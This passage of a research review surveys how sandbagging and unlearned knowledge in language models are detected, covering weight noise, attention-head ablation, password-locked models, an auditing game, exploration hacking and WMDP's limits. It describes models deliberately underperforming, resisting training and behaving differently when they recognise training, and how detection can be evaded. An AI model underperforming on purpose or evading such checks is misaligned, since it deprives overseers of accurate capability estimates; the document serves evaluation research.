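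On multiple-choice tests, a model may sandbag by favouring certain letters. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models on 2,000 ten-option questions. Only Llama-3-8B meaningfully followed the instruction to underperform, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. It chose option E for 51% of the questions, and F or G for most of the rest.

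Cacioli then rotated the options so that each answer appeared under a different letter. The model still chose E about half the time. It was right on 72.1% of the questions whose correct answer was now at E, and on 4.3% of those whose correct answer was at A. If it had been identifying the right answer and avoiding it, moving that answer to E should not have raised its accuracy.

The evidence for a fixed preference is weaker for individual questions. Cacioli had decided in advance that the model would have to repeat the same letter on more than half the questions after the rotation. It did so on 37.3%, so the main test was inconclusive. The content of the questions also still had some influence. The model chose E 72% of the time when E was right, and the figures imply that it did so about 47% of the time when E was wrong.

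Fine-tuning a model to sandbag can produce a similar preference. Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a weaker model and varied how strongly this training affected it. At the strongest settings, up to 97% of its new errors on multiple-choice questions were answers with the same letter. In a milder version, the training mostly added a nearly constant bonus to the score for D. Subtracting the average bonus from the output raised accuracy from 52.6% to 73.2% without changing the weights.

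Noise could easily disrupt a preference this simple, because any draw that weakened the bonus could let the model's knowledge decide more of its answers. This might explain the gains that Tice and colleagues found, but neither Cacioli nor Gan and colleagues tested noise on these letter preferences. Before adding noise, an evaluator could run an easier check by counting the letters a model chooses and then rotating the options. This check will miss a sandbagging model that spreads its errors evenly, and Gan and colleagues found that an adversary who knew about the shift could cancel it.

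### Switching off chosen attention heads

Noise disturbs every weight, including those that support the ability the tester wants to reveal. Niyigaba and colleagues tried to find the parts of the network most involved in sandbagging and switch off only those. They worked with attention heads, the components in each layer that move information between tokens.

They gave each model 400 MMLU questions, once with an honest prompt and once with a sandbagging prompt, and recorded the output of every head just before the answer. For each pair of heads i and j, they then measured how closely the two outputs varied together from question to question:

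S_ij = −½ × Σ log(1 − ρ²)

Here each ρ measures the correlation between some combination of numbers in one head's output and some combination in the other's. The score is zero if the two heads are unrelated and grows rapidly as a correlation approaches one. A single correlation of 0.5 adds about 0.14 to the score, while one of 0.9 adds 0.83.

Niyigaba and colleagues treated the strongest 25% of head pairs as links in a network. An algorithm then grouped heads that worked closely together under the honest prompt. Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer links within their own groups. This happened in all four models and with all four grouping algorithms they tried. Rewording the honest prompt caused much smaller changes.

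They ranked the heads by how many links each had lost and set the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero at the last token of the prompt. On WMDP, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 30.3% to 61.3% and Mistral-24B's from 24.8% to 45.5%. Weight noise had brought the two models to 49.0% and 33.1%. Zeroing the same number of random heads left them at 28.1% and 22.2%, so the gains depended on which heads were zeroed. On MMLU, zeroing the highest-ranked heads lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points in any of the four models.

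Another version trained a small adjustment to the selected heads, using four questions with correct answers. All four models then scored between 57% and 63.6% on WMDP. GPT-OSS-20B, which noise had made worse, rose from 48.8% to 57.5%. This version is partly fine-tuning, but four examples could not have taught the models the test's answers.

The method's main weakness is that it needs an honest state of the model to compare with the sandbagging one. In the prompted experiments, the tester already has a prompt that makes the model answer honestly and could just use that. A real evaluator may not know what would make a model stop sandbagging. Adding noise requires only a way to score the answers, with no honest state for comparison and no correct examples to train on.

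Niyigaba and colleagues addressed this with password-locked models, without using the password. As a substitute for the honest state, they started the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to giving the correct answer. The trained adjustment then brought two locked Mistral models to 52.3% and 51.6%, while noise left both below 16%. But the opening phrase alone produced 57.0% and 50.3%, so for these models the analysis of attention heads added little to a simple change in the prompt.

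The low scores from adding noise also conflict with Tice and colleagues' success on a password-locked model, so noise evidently does not recover the hidden ability in every locked model. The difference could come from the models, how the locks were trained, or averaging runs instead of picking the best.

### Would noise expose an unlearned model?

No one appears to have published an experiment that runs the same sweep of noise levels on an unlearned language model and checks whether the forgotten ability returns. Researchers have usually relied on other tests. Dang and colleagues, for example, tried to recover knowledge from unlearned models with fine-tuning, optimised prompts and direct changes to the activations. They did use random noise, but to make unlearning more robust.

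The nearest evidence comes from Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments on two other Mistral models, whose password locks were strengthened with circuit breaking. After noise was added to their weights, one scored 0.00% and the other 0.11%. The models were probably not giving usable answers at all, since choosing letters at random would have scored about 25%.

Fine-tuning on a few correct examples brought the first model to 58.4%, and starting its reply with the committing phrase brought it to 60.8%, so the knowledge was still there. A tester who had used only noise would have found no sign of it. Circuit breaking resembles RMU closely enough that noise might also miss knowledge in a model unlearned with RMU. The comparison is limited, however, because these models had learned to withhold answers until they saw a password, and an unlearned model has no such trigger.

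There is also reason to expect unlearning to withstand noise better than prompted sandbagging. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the honest behaviour remains available under another prompt, whereas unlearning changes the weights themselves. With RMU, for instance, small random changes to the weights are unlikely to cancel the large vector that the model learns to add to its activations.

Quantization restored text that some models had unlearned, but this is not good evidence that random noise would, because rounding can return weights to their values before unlearning and random noise has no tendency to do so. Developers can also train a model to resist noise. Fan and colleagues added weight noise during unlearning, and a noise test would probably recover little from the resulting model, even though fine-tuning restored most of its score. Someone who wanted a model to sandbag could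 use the same kind of training to keep noise from undoing the underperformance.

A positive result would still be valuable. If an unlearned model scored 26% on WMDP and a noised copy scored 50% on questions that weren't used to choose the noise, the knowledge was almost certainly already in the unlearned model's weights. Even picking the best of 500 noised copies by their test scores would add at most about 9 bits of information, since 2⁹ is 512. A noise test also takes little computation beyond running the benchmark repeatedly, so a tester could try it before any fine-tuning.

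## Fine-tuning to restore ability that a model withholds

Fine-tuning on a few correct examples often recovers an ability that weight noise fails to reveal. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested both methods on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning restored the ability in all eleven, while weight noise of the kind Tice and colleagues used failed each time.

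Testers call a task paired with a good answer a demonstration. A few demonstrations are not enough to teach a model a skill, but training on them can switch it from giving weak answers to giving good ones it could already produce. The unlearned models that recovered after training on five or eight examples are a similar case.

### Why one demonstration can be enough

As a simplification, suppose a password-locked model without its password answers in one of two ways. It uses its full ability with probability g and imitates a weaker model with probability 1 − g. Let S be the probability of a given demonstration under the first way of answering and W its probability under the second. Then

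r = gS / (gS + (1 − g)W)

is the probability that a model which produced the demonstration was using its full ability. The push that training on this demonstration gives towards full ability is r − g. (This is the slope of the demonstration's log-probability with respect to the log-odds of g.)

As a made-up example, suppose g is 0.001 and the demonstration is a 200-token program, with each token 10% more likely under full ability. S is then about 190 million times W, so r is almost 1 and the push on g is nearly as strong as it can be. If the demonstration is instead a single answer letter, with a probability of 0.8 under full ability and 0.3 under imitation, r is only 0.0027 and the push is about 600 times weaker. One long answer can therefore push g as much as hundreds of short ones. If the same g applies to every question, raising it on one question improves the answers to all of them.

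Le and colleagues found something close to such a switch in real models. They averaged a model's activations with and without the password and took the direction v, of length one, that leads from one average to the other. They then replaced each activation h with

h − (h·v)v + tv

which sets its position along v to t and changes nothing else. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. As they moved t from the first value to the second, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way and then rose steeply.

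Setting t to the unlocked value at a few layers recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy in the eleven models without changing the weights, so the ability must already have been there. The threshold may also explain why noise failed, since a random change to the weights will rarely push the activations far enough in one particular direction to reach it. Like switching off attention heads, the method requires a comparison with the model in a state where it does not withhold the ability, which Le and colleagues obtained by using the password.

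### Earlier experiments with password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models to find out when fine-tuning reveals a hidden ability. They locked models of about 7 billion weights and then tried to recover the ability without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked the others too, even when each kind had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked subjects.

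The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, surpassed Llama-7B but often stayed well below their full ability, however many demonstrations they saw. This is a problem for testing the most capable models, because perhaps no person or other model can write demonstrations as good as the answers a tester wants to recover.

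Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations. The model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden coding ability this way, but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were rarely correct solutions to reward. A model might also deliberately resist reinforcement learning by not exploring the actions that would earn a reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that did this.

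Most of these locks were added by a short round of fine-tuning, so they may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model learns during its main training. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models trained to apply sequences of simple functions. Models locked throughout training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, but the number was still small.

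In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues added circuit breaking to some of the models to make their hidden abilities harder to recover. According to Le and colleagues, both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation, so the study recommended fine-tuning.

### An audit of five models

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew from the start that the model was withholding ability, which an auditor does not know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether a team of auditors could tell sandbagging models from honest ones.

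A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of tasks, and Oak only on computer-security challenges that required using software tools. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest, though some had odd habits that could arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people received the models without knowing which were which. They could compare them with Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model they knew to be honest.

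The red team also chose five tests: BIG-Bench Hard for reasoning, BigCodeBench for programming, GPQA Diamond for difficult science questions, Intercode CTF for security challenges, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. An honest model could not score more than 5 points below the model it was made from.

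In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes to look for signs of deception in each model's activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. The table shows the team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging. A classification counted as correct if the estimate was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one.

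| Model | Actual behaviour | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only Oak correctly in the first phase. It was so sure of Cedar that it called Cedar the only model fit for deployment. Prompting caused many of the mistakes, since honest models sometimes improved with prompts unrelated to the task. The probes showed signs of deception in Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, and the team did not trust them enough to act on the result.

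The second phase raised the total to two of five, Cedar and Maple. That count depends heavily on the cut-offs, because the team gave both Maple and Oak 49%, which was right for Maple and wrong for Oak. The researchers also think the rules encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence. The blue team had done better in an easier trial game with different models, where it caught one of two sandbagging models and did not wrongly accuse any honest ones.

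### What a single demonstration recovered

In the second phase, the blue team relied mainly on fine-tuning with one demonstration. For each model and test, the team chose a problem that the model usually got wrong and Claude Opus 4 usually got right. It trained the model repeatedly on Claude's solution to that problem, then measured the model's score on the whole test.

The table shows the results, in percent, for the two sandbagging models. The last column gives the score of the original Llama-3.3-70B after the same training.

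| Model and test | Before training | After training | With password, no training | Original Llama after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75 | 92 | 90 | 91 |
| Cedar, BigCodeBench | 44 | 53 | 48 | 50 |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 37 | 54 | 45 | 55 |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF | 31 | 59 | 58 | 63 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Oak, Intercode CTF | 28 | 64 | 41 | 63 |

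In every case, one demonstration raised the score above what the password alone had unlocked. The Oak result came after the game because the blue team ran out of time to set up training on tool-use tasks. The researchers believe that a gain this large would have convinced the team that Oak was sandbagging.

Oak gained 36 points, but its password unlocked only 13, so the gain greatly overstates how much ability it was withholding. Preparing Oak had also damaged its general skill at these challenges. Even with the password it scored 41%, compared with 56% for the original Llama before any training. The demonstration apparently repaired that damage too, then added the small improvement it also gave the original Llama.

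The last column is therefore the better standard for judging recovery, for the same reason that Deeb and Roger gave both their models the extra training. By that standard, both sandbagging models recovered all or nearly all of their ability.

### Why a gain does not prove sandbagging

Honest models improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on GPQA Diamond from 55% to 65%, and the blue team still believed that it was sandbagging on that benchmark. The smaller Llama used as the trusted reference rose from 61% to 71% on BIG-Bench Hard. The team knew that this model was honest, so they became less confident that a 10-point gain was evidence of sandbagging.

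On tic-tac-toe, Baobab's score rose from 28% to 98% and Maple's from 5% to 59%. These gains were even more misleading. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the game in the demonstration.

Outside tic-tac-toe, no honest model gained more than 10 points. Cedar and Oak gained at least 17 points wherever they were withholding more than 5. A cut-off of about 15 points would have separated the two groups, but the blue team had no way to know that in advance. There is also little reason to expect the same cut-off to work elsewhere, because there were only two sandbagging models, both made from the same Llama model.

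Taylor and Bloom, who co-wrote the study, think that part of the difficulty came from its design. Many honest models are under-elicited, meaning that a better prompt or a little training would raise their scores even though no one has made them do badly on purpose. Password-locked models are similar because they also perform better in some circumstances than in others. The red team could have removed this overlap by fine-tuning the honest models on each test beforehand, but no one will have done that in a real audit.

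Removing underperformance is easier than diagnosing it. A developer who wants to know what a model can do can fine-tune it on every test, without having to determine whether it was sandbagging or just under-elicited. A detector has to identify the sandbagging models without flagging the others. The study recommends that developers look into this kind of training before they test for dangerous abilities.

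Detecting sandbagging would still be useful. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary for general readers, points out that a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways too. Outside testers also often lack the access needed to train a model. Even with access, they may be unable to write a good demonstration for open-ended work such as research, where a perfect answer is hard to define.

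Password-locked models may also poorly represent models that decide for themselves to underperform. Such a model might have to reason about when to underperform, which an auditor could notice in its written reasoning. But it might also recognise that it was in training, perform well there and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

### Training on a different task

If good demonstrations are unavailable for one test, an auditor might train the model on demonstrations from another and hope that the effect carries over. This worked for Cedar, whose score rose by 17 points on Intercode CTF and 41 points on tic-tac-toe after training on a GPQA Diamond demonstration. Training on any test except tic-tac-toe had similar effects.

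The blue team fine-tuned Oak on reasoning and programming, but its security score did not improve, so the team stopped suspecting the model. Later tests confirmed that a demonstration from BIG-Bench Hard raised Oak's score on that test by 7 points but did not raise its score on the security challenges. Greenblatt and colleagues had found the same limit in 2024, when demonstrations from an unlocked subject did little to improve performance on the locked ones. An auditor who doesn't know where a model is sandbagging therefore has to train it on every test that matters.

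A model isn't necessarily sandbagging if fine-tuning it on one task also improves its score on another. Training the trusted Llama on a single programming demonstration raised its reasoning score by about 10 points, as much as training on reasoning did.

The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. The team reasoned that a model might underperform for much the same reason that it refuses. Training on about 4,000 examples brought refusals close to zero, but none of the five models improved on the tests, and most scores fell. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way. The researchers note that those studies often used training examples much closer to the tests, so the gains may have come from practice at the task itself.

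### Noise on the same models

After the game, the researchers tried adding noise to Cedar and Oak by putting random numbers into LoRA weights, instead of adding a random number to every weight. On models prompted to sandbag, this noise typically gave an improvement ratio of about 2.

On tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, the ratio of best score to starting score averaged only 1.094, compared with 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. A model that starts at 40% would reach about 44% or 42% at these ratios, and 80% at a ratio of 2. The difference between the averages was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but individual ratios varied so much that a single ratio would be weak evidence about a model. Adding noise also took a lot of computation because each test had to run many times.

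The researchers suggest that the effect of noise may reflect under-elicitation in general. The ratios had a correlation of 0.74 with how far the model's score had fallen below the original Llama's on the same test, and the relationship was about the same with and without the password. Noise also raised Oak's score on BIG-Bench Hard. The red team had never trained Oak to sandbag on that test, but had accidentally made it score 8 points lower than the original.

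Some of this correlation is built into the measurements. A low score before noise increases both the drop from the original and the ratio, which divides by that score. Chance errors in the starting score would therefore produce some correlation even if noise had no real effect. But if the suggestion is right, noise, like a demonstration, can show that a model is able to do better without showing why it did badly. On these models, noise was also much less reliable than a demonstration at showing this.

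### Estimating the worst case before release

Another reason for a developer to fine-tune an open-weight model before releasing it is to find out what the model could do after someone else trains it further. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches one.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model, mainly with reinforcement learning, to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the resulting models.

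Fine-tuning cut refusals almost to zero with no loss of general ability. Scores rose on many biology tests, partly because the model now answered questions it had refused before. On one set of written questions, the version intended for release scored zero because it refused every time, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

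In cybersecurity, training made little difference. The model had never refused these tests, so there was no refusal to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which its earlier training was already meant to correct.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests and about the same as o3, on average, on outside biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

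Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models to see how much its release would add to existing capabilities. In biology, gpt-oss was slightly ahead, but the other models had not had the same fine-tuning, so the comparison probably overstated its lead. The researchers concluded that the release would add little risk, but they warned against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each was only slightly better than the last.

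Even a thorough test of this kind can underestimate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and gave the model only simple tools. They did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their conclusion also applies only to a model from 2025. They expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level.

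As of November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) called testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release. It also listed other changes users can make that developers should consider, including quantization, pruning, distillation and merging with other models. Existing safeguards usually fail against this range of changes, so developers have to decide whether to release a model based on what it can do without safeguards.

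## What WMDP scores measure

Developers need a way to measure how dangerous a model is before deciding whether to release it, and unlearning research has mostly used WMDP. A WMDP score indicates how dangerous a model is only if the questions cover hazardous knowledge, the model's multiple-choice answers show whether it has that knowledge, and the knowledge would help someone carry out an attack.

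### Harmless questions

Although experts checked every WMDP question, some are ordinary. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) judged that 20 of a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge. An introductory computing course could cover some of these, such as which command changes a file's permissions and what people use to compress files.

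Ideal unlearning would leave a model guessing on the 108 hazardous questions but still able to answer the 20 harmless ones. The model in this experiment, Gemma 2 9B, originally got 58% of the cybersecurity questions right. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions, its score after unlearning would be

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 = 38.6 / 128 ≈ 30%

This is probably too low, because the harmless questions tend to be more basic than the rest. If the model answered all 20 correctly, its ideal score would be 37%. The sample is also small, so the true share of harmless questions could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 23%, which would put the lower estimate between 28% and 33%. Other experts might also draw the line between harmless and dangerous knowledge differently.

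Zephyr-7B started at 45% on the cybersecurity questions, so the same calculation gives it an ideal score of about 28%. Ordinary NPO fine-tuning brings it to 28.2%, and GRIN brings it to 26.0%. GRIN's result looks better if the target is 25%, as papers on unlearning usually assume. But if its further drop of two points is not random variation, it may come from the loss of harmless knowledge about computers.

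### Answers by elimination

A model can also get a question right without knowing the answer, by ruling out the other options. If it can do this for a share e of the questions and guesses on the rest, its score is

e + 0.25 × (1 − e)

The formula gives 40% when e = 20%, which almost exactly matches the WMDP biology score of O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model. That model's score fell to about chance when the other options were hidden, so elimination probably explains most of its advantage over guessing.

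So a model of this kind would probably score closer to 40% than to 25% if it had never learned the hazardous material. An unlearned model that scores 26% on the biology questions may have lost both the hazardous knowledge and some of its ability to reason about the answer options.

The problem is worse in *TOFU*, the test with invented authors. Gemma 2 9B answered more than 60% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without training on the authors. One question asks how a novelist uses her Chilean background. Only one of the six options describes Chilean culture as part of her work, and several others include an explicit statement that they don't fit her heritage. Before using the test, Easley and Farquhar removed the questions that a model could guess this way.

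### What a score near 25% can hide

Random error puts a limit on what a score can show. For a model that guesses on n questions and has a probability p of getting each one right, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model guesses on all 1,273 biology questions, with a 25% chance of getting each one right, the standard error of its score is 1.2 percentage points. It would score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time. But a model that knew the answers to 41 of the questions and guessed on the others would also score about 27.4% on average. A model that scores at chance level may therefore still remember a few dozen facts, and its average score doesn't show how dangerous those facts are.

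The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but Deeb and Roger found that many overlap. If the 76% of questions that their strict filter discarded added no information, the standard error would roughly double, to 2.5 points. The true figure is probably much closer to 1.2.

A broken model also scores about 25%. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one unlearned by gradient ascent and the other by gradient difference, each answered 314 of the 1,273 biology questions and 528 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions correctly. These identical scores are unlikely to be a coincidence, and most likely both models gave the same letter for nearly every question. Their MMLU scores were also close to chance, so their low WMDP scores show only that they could no longer answer questions.

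### Why a letter hides a refusal

The usual way of scoring WMDP compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, so it cannot record a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would refuse if the scoring allowed it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B every WMDP question both with its four options and as an open question. They reworded some questions for the open version, for example changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

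They sampled ten answers to every open question from Llama and searched them for refusal phrases such as "I can't". For the multiple-choice version, they counted a refusal whenever the most likely next token in the model's whole vocabulary was not one of the four letters. Llama refused some of the open questions most of the time, but it almost never refused them when they came with options. It also picked the right letter about as often on those questions as on the ones it never refused.

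The model seems to settle on a letter before a refusal can build up. When questions came with options, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 of Llama, while on open questions the probability of a word that begins a refusal grew gradually from about layer 11. Epifantsev and colleagues also used a refusal direction, the average difference between the model's activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. They measured how closely each question's activations matched this direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Open questions that Llama usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12. The same questions with options scored about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

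To test for cause and effect, they switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, while the probability of the refusal word rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. Choosing a letter therefore holds back refusal, but only slightly, because refusal remained unlikely even without those heads. The effect was even weaker in Qwen. In further tests, they found that the trigger was the instruction to answer with a letter.

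A WMDP score doesn't show whether a model would refuse to answer the same question from a user. This is an advantage when measuring knowledge, because refusals can hide a model's knowledge, as they did in OpenAI's written biology test of gpt-oss.

### Knowledge that other formats reveal

A model can also fail in one format and succeed in another when it has supposedly forgotten something. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain geography questions and to give a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, then suggested possible answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. Proud and Fram asked the trained copies to say yes or no to each suggestion, and chose the one with the highest value of

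log P(Yes) − log P(No)

When the true answer was among the suggestions, this method found it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original Qwen3-8B. The trained copies could evidently still identify the answers they refused to give. However, the method only works if the true answer is on the list. Over all 159 questions, it was right 83.7% of the time, while the small model's majority answer was right 85.2% of the time, so someone who already had the small model would have gained nothing by questioning the larger one.

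RMU's results also depended on the kind of question. In eight runs, Proud and Fram edited layer 27 of Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B to remove geographical facts. The true answer came first only 47% to 60% of the time when they ranked possible answers by how likely the model was to write them, but it came first for every fact when they ranked the answers by the probability of "Yes". The facts remained detectable even though the edits did more collateral damage than Proud and Fram allowed.

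A third experiment used four options, as WMDP does. Five models had learned to refuse questions about invented film directors, with a defence meant to make the refusals hard to remove. After an attack removed the refusals, the models wrote the correct director's name at most 46% of the time, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. Given four names, they ranked the right one first 94% to 99% of the time. The gap between writing and ranking is less certain than it looks, because Proud and Fram chose attacks that kept ranking accuracy above 90% and tested the two formats on different questions.

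None of these experiments used hazardous knowledge, but they suggest that a four-option test can reveal more than an open question and still miss facts that a yes-or-no question would reveal. Which unlearning method appears to work best can also depend on the format. The table shows how three methods changed Gemma 2 9B in Easley and Farquhar's cybersecurity experiment. LIRA, their own method, trains the model to represent requests for unwanted knowledge the same way as ordinary questions. The last two columns give the increase in loss when the model predicted written answers.

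| Method | Change in WMDP cybersecurity score | Loss on answers to forget | Loss on answers to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −21.2 points | +5.4 | 0.0 |
| RMU | −24.0 points | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | −1.1 points | +35.5 | +1.9 |

RMU lowered the WMDP score slightly more than LIRA did, but LIRA had a much larger effect on written answers. LIRA raised the loss on correct answers by 5.4, which makes each correct token about 220 times less likely, while RMU raised it by 1.7, which makes each token only about 5 times less likely. Gradient difference made the correct written answers practically impossible to produce, but the model still chose the right letter almost as often as before, so a tester with only the WMDP score would conclude that it had forgotten almost nothing.

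### How selective the forgetting was

An average MMLU score can hide damage to subjects close to the target. TRIAGE, an evaluation method published in September 2026, therefore compares three groups of questions. The first contains WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The second covers neighbouring subjects that the model should still know, taken from MMLU's sections on virology, college biology and computer security. The third contains the rest of MMLU.

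RMU's effect on Llama-3.1-8B shows why the second group matters. The WMDP biology score fell from 69.8% to 32.9% and the cybersecurity score from 44.2% to 25.9%, while accuracy on the rest of MMLU fell by one point. But the model answered 58 of MMLU's 100 computer security questions correctly, compared with 82 for a version treated with ATU, a method that left the model practically unchanged. In virology and college biology together, the RMU model answered 188 of 310 questions correctly and the ATU version 199, a difference that could be due to chance.

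TRIAGE also looks inside the model, at how sensitive its predictions are to each weight. The measure is Fisher information, as in Fisher forgetting. If F and F′ are the lists of these values before and after unlearning, then

shift = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖

The researchers calculated this shift for text on the target subjects, text on neighbouring subjects and general Wikipedia text, and used the three values to sort unlearning methods into four classes. They then fine-tuned most of the resulting models on 50 documents from the forget set, five times over, and measured how much of the WMDP score returned. The table shows their results for 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B.

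| Class | Shift in sensitivity | Methods | WMDP points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Below 1.5% on all text | ATU, Obliviate, RSV | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Partially localised | Larger on the target than on neighbouring text | RMU | 27.4 |
| Collateral dominant | At least as large on neighbouring text as on the target | Adaptive-RMU, DPO, NPO, SimNPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Globally destructive | On general text, over 1% and at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two shifts | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA, SPUL | 0.0 to 1.2 (SPUL not tested) |

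Three methods changed almost nothing, four changed neighbouring subjects at least as much as the target, and four changed the whole model. Only RMU affected the target most, but the difference was small, with shifts of 7.0% on the target and 6.0% on neighbouring text. In the main results, this difference came entirely from cybersecurity. The two shifts were about equal in biology, although a separate check of the biology text found a small difference.

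Yet RMU did the most harm to neighbouring knowledge in cybersecurity, as the 58 correct answers show. The same disagreement appears across all 12 methods. The difference between a method's shift in sensitivity on target text and on neighbouring text was essentially uncorrelated with the difference between the accuracy lost on target questions and on neighbouring ones (r = −0.13). *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* acknowledges that a shift in sensitivity does not prove that knowledge is gone, and that the measure may pick up changes with no visible effect on answers. The classes are useful for deciding which models need more tests, but claims about side effects should rest on accuracy on the questions.

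The counts also apply only to one model and one set of training settings. On Zephyr-7B, RMU changed neighbouring text more than the target. On Qwen3-32B it had no measurable effect, and the WMDP biology score was 81.5% before and 83.0% after. Gradient ascent raised the same Qwen model's perplexity on Wikipedia text about tenfold, but the model still scored 82.8% on WMDP biology and 81.7% on MMLU. Multiple-choice scores can therefore miss serious damage as well as hidden knowledge.

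In the relearning test, models that had barely changed regained almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing. Models subjected to globally destructive methods also regained little, because they had collapsed. Collapse is sometimes reversible. Gradient ascent had ruined the Zephyr model, but relearning raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55% and its average WMDP score by 17 points, though better guessing could explain part of the WMDP gain.

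Selective forgetting looks much easier when the model learned the target through fine-tuning. On MUSE's test with novels, NPO shifted Llama-3.1-8B's sensitivity by 13.3% on the target books and by 0.03% on related text. On WMDP, the same method shifted sensitivity twice as much on neighbouring text as on the target. As with Deeb and Roger's random birthdays, success at removing material learned in a short round of fine-tuning is a poor guide to success at removing knowledge from pretraining.

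### From knowledge to practical ability

Even a perfect test of hazardous knowledge would not measure how much a model could help an attacker. Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download, scored 81.5% on WMDP biology and 60.1% on cybersecurity before unlearning, similar to GPT-4's scores in 2024. When ordinary open models score this high, much more capable models have little room to score higher.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested practical help directly, in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Laboratory work requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, and a model that knows the right facts may not be able to provide either through chat.

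The models may still have helped a little, because a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit. The trial also did not test experienced biologists, who may need help with different problems, or models released since. But it shows that a model's knowledge of biology is not enough to predict how much a beginner will achieve with it.

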